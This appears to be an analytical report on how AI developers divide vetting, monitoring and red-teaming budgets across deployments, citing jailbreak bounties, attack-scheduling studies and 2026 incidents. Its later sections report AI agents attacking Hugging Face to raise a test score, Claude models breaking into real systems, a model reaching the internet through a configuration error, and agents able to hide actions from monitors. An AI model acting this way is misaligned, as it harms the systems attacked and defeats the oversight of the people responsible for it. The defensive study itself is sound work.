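Vetting works like an outer layer of protection. If it stops 95% of attackers, and half of those who get in succeed, the overall chance of success is 2.5%, slightly lower than if it were halved five times. But the 95% would be an average across attackers, and vetting may stop nearly every casual attacker while hardly slowing down a government that can set up a real company. Repeated attempts also make vetting less effective. If each false application has an independent 5% chance of approval, an attacker who makes 20 has a 64% chance of getting in. Applications take more time and paperwork than jailbreak attempts, though, so the developer has a better chance of noticing a series of them.

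An attacker can avoid vetting by taking over an approved account. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys since September 2026. Reduced refusals are off by default, and customers can't pass their access on to outsiders. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API must also connect from an approved network address.

The developer pays for vetting by the applicant and for monitoring by the exchange. If checking an applicant takes an hour, vetting 5,000 applicants takes about as much staff time as reviewing 12 days of flags from the large deployment. Vetting also makes later review less productive. If it removed nine-tenths of the attackers from the small deployment and no legitimate users, five attacks a day would remain among the same 50 false flags. Reviewers would read about 12 flags for each attack they found, instead of two. The developer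 could raise the threshold again or move some reviewers elsewhere.

According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Defenders can run those models too, but they lose the lead that a better model could give them, and they have to find every serious flaw while an attacker needs only one. A better model could help them a lot. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox.

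A content classifier is much less useful inside the Red tier, where requests for working exploits are normal. Reviewers need to know whether the customer has permission to attack the target system, and they often can't tell that from the exchange. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope its users set, and added further monitoring for high-risk requests. A developer could also audit each customer's projects. Auditing 500 approved organisations for half a day each every three months would take about four full-time reviewers, compared with the 50 needed to read every flag from the large public deployment.

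## How much red-teaming each deployment needs

The main benefit of red-teaming is learning whether a developer's safeguards work, and this information is most valuable where their failure would do the most harm.

### What one cycle is worth

With four units on A, two on B and none on C, the expected loss from an attack is 4 at every deployment. Suppose each deployment has a 20% chance of a hidden flaw that cancels all its protection, and that the attacker will find any such flaw. An attack on a flawed A causes the full loss of 64. A red-teaming cycle that is sure to find the flaw in time for repair therefore saves 60 in one case out of five, or 12 on average. At B, the same cycle saves 12 in one case out of five, or 2.4 on average. At C it saves nothing, because C has no protection for a flaw to cancel.

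More generally, let $h_i$ be the chance of a hidden flaw at deployment *i*, *d* the chance that a cycle finds it, and *r* the chance that the developer then repairs it before an attack. If $s_i$ is the attacker's chance of success while the protection works, the cycle is worth

$$h_i\,d\,r\,(1-s_i)\,L_i .$$

This treats each deployment separately, but an attacker who finds flaws at both A and B will use the one at A. Testing B but not A is therefore worth only about 1.9.

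A gets twice as much protection as B, but its first red-teaming cycle is worth five times as much as B's. The less likely testers are to find a hidden flaw, the longer A should keep priority. If a cycle finds a hidden flaw half the time, the first three cycles at A are worth 6, 3 and 1.5, and the first at B is worth 1.2, so a plan fixed in advance would give A three cycles before B got one. If a cycle finds a hidden flaw only a quarter of the time, A should get the first six. A developer that can run only two or three cycles should normally run them all on A.

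A cycle at C could still be worthwhile if testers discovered that misuse there was more harmful than the developer thought. There is a 20% chance that C's true loss is 8. If the developer learned this before an attack, it could move some protection to C and limit the loss to about 5, so the information is worth about 0.6.

### Whether the developer repairs the flaw

The published record on repairs is fairly good, although it comes largely from developers and the testers who work with them. In a test of ChatGPT Agent summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new vulnerabilities and built an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI released fixes within one business day. In response to government testers' findings, Anthropic changed the design of its classifiers as well as particular filters.

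OpenAI also used universal jailbreaks from its automated red-teaming to improve GPT-5.6's safeguards, then trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate halved a little more than twice. The gain may be smaller against jailbreaks that OpenAI hasn't collected.

For an open-weight model, *r* is close to zero after release. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, notes that developers can't patch weaknesses in a model they no longer host. A red-team cycle on such a model has to come early enough to change what the developer releases.

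Repairing a shared classifier may also leave some deployments vulnerable. While developing their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. Each deployment therefore needs its own end-to-end check, even if testers have examined the classifier thoroughly elsewhere.

### What failed attempts prove

Testers often finish a cycle without finding anything serious. Suppose they make *n* independent attempts, each with the same chance *p* of success. The chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest *p* that the result leaves plausible at the usual 95% level:

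$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After a thousand failures in a row, the success rate could still be about one in 330. If one of *n* attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate rises to about 4.7/*n*.

To limit the expected loss per attempt to the same level at every deployment, a developer needs more failed red-team attempts where a successful attack would cause a larger loss. Keeping the expected loss below 0.001 takes about 192,000 consecutive failed attempts at A, 48,000 at B and 12,000 at C. Few developers could get that many from human testers for every deployment.

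Anthropic came close to A's number with its final classifier system. Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers found one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They estimated the hours from usage logs and counted attempts only from people whose requests the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, since others may have had no interest in red-teaming. The observed rate is about 5 flaws per million attempts, but the upper bound is 24 per million.

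| Classifier system | Attempts | Serious flaws found | 95% upper bound, per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 30 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 28 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 18 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 24 |

The final system has the lowest observed rate but not the lowest upper bound, because testers made far fewer attempts on it than on the two-stage system. If testers had made about 59,000 more attempts on the final system without finding another serious flaw, the two bounds would have been equal.

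Even these bounds are too optimistic, because the attempts weren't independent. Testers averaged 114 attempts an hour, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. If every hundred attempts tested one separate idea, the testers tried about 2,000 ideas, and the upper bound on the success rate is 0.24% per idea. An attacker with 300 new ideas could then have about an even chance of finding a serious flaw.

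Attackers learn as they go, so a hundred testers who each give up after an hour provide little evidence about one attacker who persists for a hundred hours. The bounds also don't cover attackers more skilled than the testers, such as the outside experts who broke the two-stage system.

Counting hours avoids treating every small variation as a new test. The bounty testers found no jailbreak of the final system that worked on all eight questions. Under the same rule, 1,736 hours without one means the true rate could still be as high as one every 580 hours. That is about fourteen weeks of work for one person, or a week and a half for a team of ten, which a government or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford.

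The tester who found the one serious flaw reported spending 30 hours on it, but testers across the whole programme spent 1,736 hours in total. The 30-hour figure would be a poor basis for a testing budget because it leaves out the time of everyone who found nothing.

### Forecasting failures that testers haven't seen

The rule for failed attempts uses only whether each attempt worked. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each prompt's chance of working, which they call its elicitation probability. A prompt that the model refuses nearly every time may still work once in ten thousand tries. The paper uses these probabilities to forecast how high the largest one will be when the model receives many more prompts.

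If *p* is the largest elicitation probability expected among *n* prompts, they find that the logarithm of 1/*p* tends to shrink by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in a million tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Applying that factor again gives about one in 460 for the best of 10,000 prompts, and one in 60 for the best of 100,000. A developer that saw no harmful answers in its test could therefore still expect a jailbreak that works this often to turn up after release.

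The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test, so a few unusual prompts can skew its forecasts. Jones and colleagues checked it on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. Forecasts for up to 90,000 prompts, based on tests of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

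Most of these checks measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less compute than generating and grading whole answers. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right in three-quarters of cases about whether any prompt would work more than half the time.

The method works better for careless misuse of a popular deployment than for concentrated attacks. It assumes that later prompts resemble those in the test, and Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt. A developer could use it to decide whether B needs more testing before its traffic grows a hundredfold, but clearing A for release on the same basis would be risky.

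Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to divide a computing budget between two models that write attack prompts. One wrote better prompts but used 10 to 100 times as much compute per prompt. Following the forecasts led to the better use of the budget in 63% of cases, against 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often overall. The forecasts were right 79% of the time when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference to the best prompt's chance of success. The model that used less compute per prompt was often the better choice because it could write many more prompts.

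### Which attacks to try first

A tester who can't try every known attack has to decide which to try first. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies this choice with a library of 30 published attacks and a limit of five tries per harmful request. The simplest scheduler ranks attacks by how often they worked in earlier tests. Another uses a language model to identify attacks that suit the request. A third updates its ranking as results come in, and the last combines all three kinds of information.

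The updating scheduler uses Thompson sampling. It keeps a range of plausible success rates for each attack, draws one rate at random from each range, and tries the attacks from the highest draw to the lowest. Attacks with good records usually come early, and uncertain ones occasionally do too. The researchers gave past results the weight of five tries, so an attack that used to work 80% of the time starts with an estimated success rate of 71%, which drops to 42% after five failures in a row.

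Against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the best order depended heavily on the defence. The table shows how often at least one of the five tries succeeded.

| Defence added to GPT-5.2 | Order based on past results | Order based on all three kinds of information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 80% |
| Reconstruction of the user's intent | 62% | 67% |
| Check for consistent answers | 51% | 55% |
| Separate detector (LlamaGuard) | 19% | 35% |

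Under the old order, the detector appeared to cut attack success by a factor of four, which is two units of protection in the running example, but under the better order it was worth little more than one unit. Once the detector was in place, the attack that had worked best fell out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the most effective. A developer that reruns last year's best attacks in last year's order may therefore think its defence has become stronger when its tests are just out of date.

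Old results are still useful when nothing better is available. Against GPT-5.2 with no defence, attacks tried in random order succeeded within five attempts on 19% of requests, compared with 77% when old results set the order. Thompson sampling, which adjusts its choices as results come in, reached 64% without any old results. A developer testing a new kind of deployment could therefore start without them, provided it lets early results change the plan.

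All 30 attacks were already public, so the study measures how quickly testers can find weaknesses to known methods. It can't show how many new methods a determined attacker would invent. To look for new methods, testers need time to work without a fixed list of attacks.

### How long experts need

AISI's figures cover attackers who invent new methods. AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart. An expert got past the earlier system's biological safeguards in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer, but it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

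The time needed to jailbreak a single model also varies with the type of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, also reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times story from May 2026 carried by The Indian Express, reports that his team had recently got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

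These times shouldn't be the only basis for a testing budget. If experts can break a deployment in 10 minutes, the developer already knows its safeguards are weak, and repairing one flaw will probably leave many others. The developer would do better to spend the next units on a stronger guardrail. Another red-team cycle is worth more where the safeguards might hold, as they might after seven hours of failed attacks, and where their failure would do serious harm.

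The expert time needed to jailbreak a system may also fall as attackers automate. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer that measured only how long a person takes to find a jailbreak could overestimate its protection against automated attacks.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about 3.4 per hundred attempts. This is thousands of times the rate of serious flaws in Anthropic's bounty, but the bounty defined a serious flaw much more strictly, and success rates are hard to compare across programmes that define success differently.

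AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Differences in ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. So a developer can't assume that a deployment running on a more capable model needs less testing.

### Staff, outside experts and bounties

Bounties can buy a lot of testing time cheaply. In Anthropic's first classifier bounty, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and the top reward was $15,000. If Anthropic had paid only its later top reward of $35,000, for the one serious flaw in its final system, testers' time would have cost about $20 an hour. The true figure depends on payments for lesser jailbreaks and on the staff time spent running the programme and judging entries.

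Bounty testers look for whatever the rules reward. Cunningham and colleagues wanted universal jailbreaks, so they paid more for jailbreaks that worked on many questions and less for narrower ones. That suits deployments that share a classifier, but it gives testers less reason to look for a narrow flaw in one deployment's file access. Testers also have little financial reason to report a jailbreak if they could earn far more by using or selling it.

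Outside experts find more vulnerabilities per hour if the developer gives them deep access. OpenAI showed AISI its safeguard prototypes, its internal rules on biological misuse and the reasoning of its safety monitors. AISI also tested versions of the model without some guardrails, and could have particular safeguards switched off to examine the others. The developer's engineers have to set up this access, and a leak of what the testers learn would help attackers.

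Such experts are also too scarce to test every customer's version of every model. AISI had about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding in May 2026, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year.

Internal teams can test much more often. They know the system and can rerun old attacks after every update, mostly using automated attackers. But they may share the assumptions of the people who built the safeguards, and the developer pays them whether or not they find anything.

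| Testers | Main cost to the developer | Best use | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal staff and automated attackers | Salaries and computing | Frequent checks of every deployment | Flaws the builders didn't think of |
| Outside experts | Engineers' time and the risk of leaks | A, with safeguards switched off one at a time | Deployments they have no time to test |
| Bounty programme | Rewards, administration and judging | Shared safeguards that need many fresh ideas | Whatever the rules don't reward |

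In the example, the developer could reserve outside experts for A, run a bounty on any classifier that A and B share, and use automated checks for C.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to giving the evaluators of their highest-risk models adequate time, staff, computing power and access. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The commitment applies to each model as a whole, so it doesn't specify how a developer should divide its testers between two deployments of the same model.

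### When to test again

A red-teaming cycle that finds no flaws becomes less informative as the deployment changes. Suppose a cycle costs as much as a loss of 3 and always finds any hidden flaw. The developer should test A again once the chance of a new flaw there reaches 5%, since 5% of A's potential loss of 60 is 3. At B, it can wait until the chance reaches 25%. If each update brings a 5% chance of a new flaw at each deployment, A needs a cycle after every update and B after every sixth.

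A new model can also change what an attack is worth. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes tests in which AI models tried to take over a simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The models had their safeguards disabled and faced no human defenders, and a mistake in the network's setup gave them an easier start than AISI intended. Still, a developer that had based its loss estimates on GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to redo them.

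If a new model doubled B's loss from 16 to 32, the same two units would leave an expected loss of 8, and a hidden flaw would add 24. B would then need a red-teaming cycle once the chance of a flaw exceeded 12.5%, which here means after every third update.

Rerunning old jailbreaks takes little effort and shows whether old flaws have come back. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. New rounds matter because the best attacks may have changed, as they did when the scheduling researchers added a detector.

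A deployment needs another test when it gains new tools, even if the model stays the same. The flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent involved ordinary software weaknesses as well as the model's behaviour, so testing the chatbot alone would probably have missed them. Before connecting B to customers' files, for example, the developer should test that connection, including what a hijacked model could do with it.

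A new group of users can make earlier forecasts unreliable, because their requests may differ from those in the test. If the same kinds of users simply send more requests, the developer can extend the forecast without starting again. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the largest elicitation probability in live traffic, so that a developer could see that a harmful answer was becoming likely before anyone received one.

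The 5% and 25% thresholds assume that a serious attack is certain. If the chance of one before the next scheduled cycle is 50%, they double to 10% and 50%. They fall again when attackers take an interest, so the developer may need to test a deployment that hasn't changed. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within a day of a model's release, so a developer that has booked all its testers months ahead may react too late.

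## Reallocating when attackers change targets

Leaving some testers and reviewers unassigned lets a developer respond when attackers change targets, but it weakens the defence in the meantime. In the running example, holding back one of the six units raises the expected loss from an attack from 4 to about 5.7. Suppose attackers sometimes find a flaw that cancels all of B's protection, and the developer can then use the spare unit to cut the loss there from 16 to 8. Holding the unit back lowers the expected loss only if more than about 17% of attacks use such a flaw, or 29% if the developer catches the flaw in time in only half of those attacks.

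Keeping people idle in reserve therefore gives up a lot of useful work. The developer could instead assign everyone and move them between deployments as attacks come in, but it would then have to predict the next targets from past attacks.

### Learning from each attack

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) compares a defender who only reacts to attacks with one who plans ahead. In each round, the defender divides a budget among possible attack routes, the attacker sees the division and attacks, and the defender learns which route the attacker took. Each unit of protection on a route raises the attacker's cost of using it by a fixed amount. The reactive defender doesn't know what the attacker values, and spends nothing on routes that nobody has used.

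Their rule gives more of the budget to whatever attackers have struck most often. If *N* deployments have come under attack, all equally hard to defend, and $n_i$ of the *T* attacks so far were on deployment *i*, its share of the budget is

$$\frac{(1+\epsilon)^{n_i}}{\sum_j (1+\epsilon)^{n_j}},\qquad \epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{T+1}} .$$

As the record grows, *ε* shrinks and each new attack moves the budget less, which keeps the defender from overreacting to the latest one.

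Barth and colleagues prove that the attacker's average profit approaches what it would be under the best fixed plan chosen with full knowledge of the system. With three deployments and a budget of six, their formula limits the excess profit per attack to 2.7 after ten attacks, 0.57 after a hundred and 0.15 after a thousand. (An equal split would make each attack cost 2.) Their guarantee for the attacker's return, meaning gain divided by cost, needs far more data. In the same example, it takes about 3,300 attacks to guarantee a return at most twice that under the best fixed plan, and about 101,000 to guarantee one within 10%. The rule may work well much sooner than the theorem guarantees.

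Learning helps most when the developer has little idea what attackers want. If one of ten thousand similar customer applications holds everything of value and the developer can't tell which one, a plan fixed in advance has to spread the budget evenly. A developer who learns from attacks can move most of the budget to that application after enough of them. The guarantee also covers several uncoordinated attackers and attackers who choose badly.

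However, the rule limits the attacker's profit rather than the developer's loss. Suppose a hundred past attacks followed the earlier pattern of 10 on A, 30 on B and 60 on C. The rule would put about 5.9 of the six units on C and almost nothing on A, because it treats an attack on A as no more important than one on C. Attackers would have to strike A another 50 times before the rule gave it as much protection as C. Barth and colleagues advise managers to discount old attacks, which would shorten the delay, but each successful attack on A would still cause a loss of 64.

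### When waiting is rational

In Böhme and Moore's iterated weakest link model, which *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) later extended, a defender can waste money by acting too early. In each round, the defender chooses which attacks to protect against, and the attacker uses the cheapest one left. The attacker knows what each attack costs but the defender doesn't, so the defender spends some money early on protecting against attacks that the attacker would never have used.

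Suppose a deployment has ten routes in, and attackers can profitably use only one, but the developer doesn't know which. Closing a route costs 1 in advance or 2 in a hurry after an attack, in the same units as losses. Closing all ten in advance costs 10, while waiting costs the loss from one successful attack plus 2. Waiting is cheaper at C (6), but not at B (18) or A (66). If attackers at C could use three of the routes one after another, waiting there would cost 18, so the developer should close all ten first.

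This is a reason to leave a known weakness open deliberately. British banks were in a similar position when they introduced chip cards. Card fraud moved online and rose far above forecasts, and many banks then gave customers card readers that checked PINs for online payments. The banks could respond after the fraud had moved because each fraudulent payment was a small loss.

Better information makes waiting less attractive. If testers could identify the one usable route at C, closing it would cost 1, while waiting costs 6, so the developer could spend up to 5 on the test. *The Days Before Zero Day* treats security work before release as spending that reduces the defender's uncertainty and also raises the attacker's costs.

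### A changing sequence of attackers

Neither model covers the case where the next attacker wants something different from the last. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) studies a defender who faces a sequence of attackers in any order, including the order that is worst for the defender. The defender knows the possible kinds of attacker and what each values, but not which kind will come next. The defender commits to a randomized choice of which targets to cover, and each attacker strikes the target that is best for it.

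They measure success by regret, the defender's total loss minus its loss under the best fixed plan chosen with hindsight. Their algorithms make the average regret per round shrink towards zero. If four in five attackers are copiers and the rest are saboteurs, a developer using such an algorithm would eventually come close to the best fixed plan's loss of 3.2 per attack, without knowing the mix in advance.

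A developer can have low regret and still respond slowly. If fifty copiers come first and then fifty saboteurs, the best fixed plan is the loss-based one, which loses 4 throughout. Switching from the tailored plan to the loss-based plan at exactly the right moment would lose only 2.5 on average, but a developer that lost 4 on average would still have no regret. Barth and colleagues say their results extend to a comparison with a planner who reallocates a fixed number of times, which is a more useful standard when attackers change.

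*Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) argues for learning because a plan computed from an inaccurate model of the attacker will itself be flawed. But a defender using Balcan and colleagues' approach still has to list the kinds of attacker beforehand. Probably no defender would have listed agents like those that attacked Hugging Face to improve a test score.

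### When one success is too many

In all three approaches, the defender can lose some rounds and carry on. Barth and colleagues list this as a condition, along with a budget that can be moved freely, and acknowledge that reacting is unsuitable against catastrophic attacks because the defender gets no next round in which to apply the lesson. A developer that waits for attackers to reveal the weakest link loses at least once, and low average regret does not make that acceptable if a single loss can outweigh all the others.

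Suppose a successful attack on A would be a catastrophe and A faces 20 serious, independent attempts a year. The relevant risk is then the chance that at least one succeeds. With four units on A, each attempt has a one-in-sixteen chance of succeeding, and the yearly risk is 72%. With all six units, it is still 27%. Keeping it below 5% would take 8.6 units, more than the whole budget.

The developer could restrict access to A instead. If that cut the number of serious attempts to two, 5.3 units would keep the annual chance below 5%. The remaining 0.7 units could protect B, where the expected loss from an attack would rise from 4 under the original plan to about 9.8. That is a large increase, but the developer could survive several losses at B and learn from them.

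So A should have a fixed minimum of protection, based on the chance of disaster the developer will accept. The developer shouldn't lower that minimum just because A's logs show few attacks. Always-on classifiers, access limits and regular tests suit this purpose. Reviewers and testers beyond the minimum can move between B and C as attacks change, and can reinforce A in an emergency. If the developer can't provide the minimum, it should limit what A can do or withdraw it.

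### What would justify a move

A rise in flags is the most obvious sign that attackers have arrived, but more users or a stricter monitor could also cause it. The small deployment in the flooding example normally had 95 flags a day, give or take about ten by chance. Ten extra flags on one day are therefore weak evidence of an attack. If the increase lasts two weeks, the 140 extra flags are well outside chance variation, though the developer still has to check that traffic and thresholds haven't changed.

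A lack of flags can mislead just as badly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers didn't run on the contractor chats for eleven months, so the lack of flags in that period was not evidence of safety. Reviewers can also dismiss valid flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its staff sometimes treated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

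Past attacks are also weak evidence of what would happen under a different allocation. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises earlier methods for ignoring how attackers adapt to their own successes and failures, and for assuming that enough early data will produce a reliable model.

Clusters of linked accounts are better evidence of a coordinated campaign than a general rise in flags. But employees of one company may look linked because they share a network and send similar requests, and an attacker can vary payment details to make one campaign look like dozens of unrelated users. Linking accounts by what they are trying to do is harder to evade, but it takes more of the reviewers' time.

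Probing may give the earliest warning, if someone recognises it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. OpenAI's technical report says that on June 27, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI closed the routes it had found, then let hacking tests resume on July 7. By the next day, agents had begun to exploit a different flaw in the same software. OpenAI had responded quickly to the earlier attack, but agents could still reach the shared service involved.

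Outside reports can reveal what internal monitors missed. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) noted that the company began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The review found that Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests that a contractor had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Casar complained that the earliest case had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic later found another case from January, which its first search of 141,000 transcripts had missed.

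However, an outside report covers only what its writers could see. OpenAI chose the dates for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR looked only briefly at what happened before July 7. A report about one company may also describe a weakness that another doesn't have, so the second company has good reason to check for it before moving protection.

### Decoy attacks

Attackers can also create false signals on purpose. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies opponents who accept a worse result now to mislead a learner and do better later.

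In the running example, a saboteur facing the minmax allocation has an expected gain of 4 wherever it attacks, so it can attack B first as a decoy without giving up any expected gain. If the developer responds to a series of attacks on B by moving two units from A to B, the saboteur's expected gain at A rises to 16.

Keeping protection at A fixed removes this reward. If the developer does need to remove protection from a deployment, it should do so slowly. If the attacker loses a net 2 a week by keeping up the decoy, the extra gain of 12 offsets only six weeks of losses, so waiting longer than that before weakening A makes the trick unprofitable. The developer should strengthen B sooner, since real attackers can switch targets within a day. Adding protection quickly but removing it slowly requires some spare capacity, such as testers who can leave less urgent work.

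### What developers moved in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic moved staff and computing power towards security in 2026, which shows how quickly developers can move resources. But many of these measures protected internal training and testing, where the danger came from the models themselves, so they are imperfect evidence of how to respond to human attackers.

Anthropic's largest transfer moved 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic says this was part of a company-wide effort that began in early April, more than three months before it found the July incidents. The transfer is often linked to those incidents, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents it as part of the response. In the same effort, some researchers moved to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Most teams had met the conditions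 for returning to their old work by early summer.

Anthropic had correctly judged that its exposure was growing, and it planned ahead. But it acknowledges that this planning overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. The failures occurred in evaluations, which it hadn't protected.

After discovering the incidents, Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor them. Most of this training had resumed by August 31. In September, Anthropic reported that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. New monitors that check transcripts afterwards would have missed the most worrying case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems under attack as simulated.

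On July 20, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents and immediately stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored them one workload at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, for models meant for release. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on August 28.

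A second trigger came on August 7, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. By August 26, it aimed to monitor every workload in which a model is connected to tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run models in the monitored workloads.

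| Measure | What moved | When | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security effort | About 150 product engineers and some researchers | From early April, before it found the incidents | A list of security changes |
| Anthropic's training pause | Higher-risk training environments | After it found the incidents in July, for several weeks | Live monitors caught the behaviour in tests |
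| OpenAI's summer pause | Training time and engineering work | After July 20; largest run restarted after 39 days | Astra avoided forbidden targets in a simulated test |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring | Computing, about 20% on top of the work monitored | Goal published 37 days after July 20 | OpenAI says it would have paged staff over a day before the breach |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training of its most capable models | Within days of a new incident, for 11 days | Testing agents found new flaws, which OpenAI repaired |

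The test of Astra used decoy targets around very hard hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But the two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't show how much the pause contributed. The claim about earlier warning comes from replaying an incident that OpenAI's staff had already studied, and a monitor can easily perform well on the attack that led to its design.

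Despite the summer's work, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused training again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of agents try to escape its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, reached the internet and communicated between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on October 1. It says the agents found no trivial route to the internet that also hid their activity from its monitors.

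In a pilot review, the outside AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a more worrying gap. Agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the repairs.

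These cases don't fit Barth and colleagues' assumption that a defender can move its budget without penalty. Anthropic stopped most new product work for weeks or months, and OpenAI reports great cost and delays to its research. A developer should therefore weigh the harm done by moving budget against the losses it expects to prevent. If moving a unit of budget does as much harm as a loss of 10 and reduces the loss from each attack by 2, the move is worthwhile only if more than five attacks come before the attackers next change targets.

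Planted attacks would give better evidence than replays of whether a move has worked. OpenAI plans to add automated probes that regularly test its controls. If its monitors caught 60 out of 60 independent planted attempts, the company could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 20 attempts of that kind.
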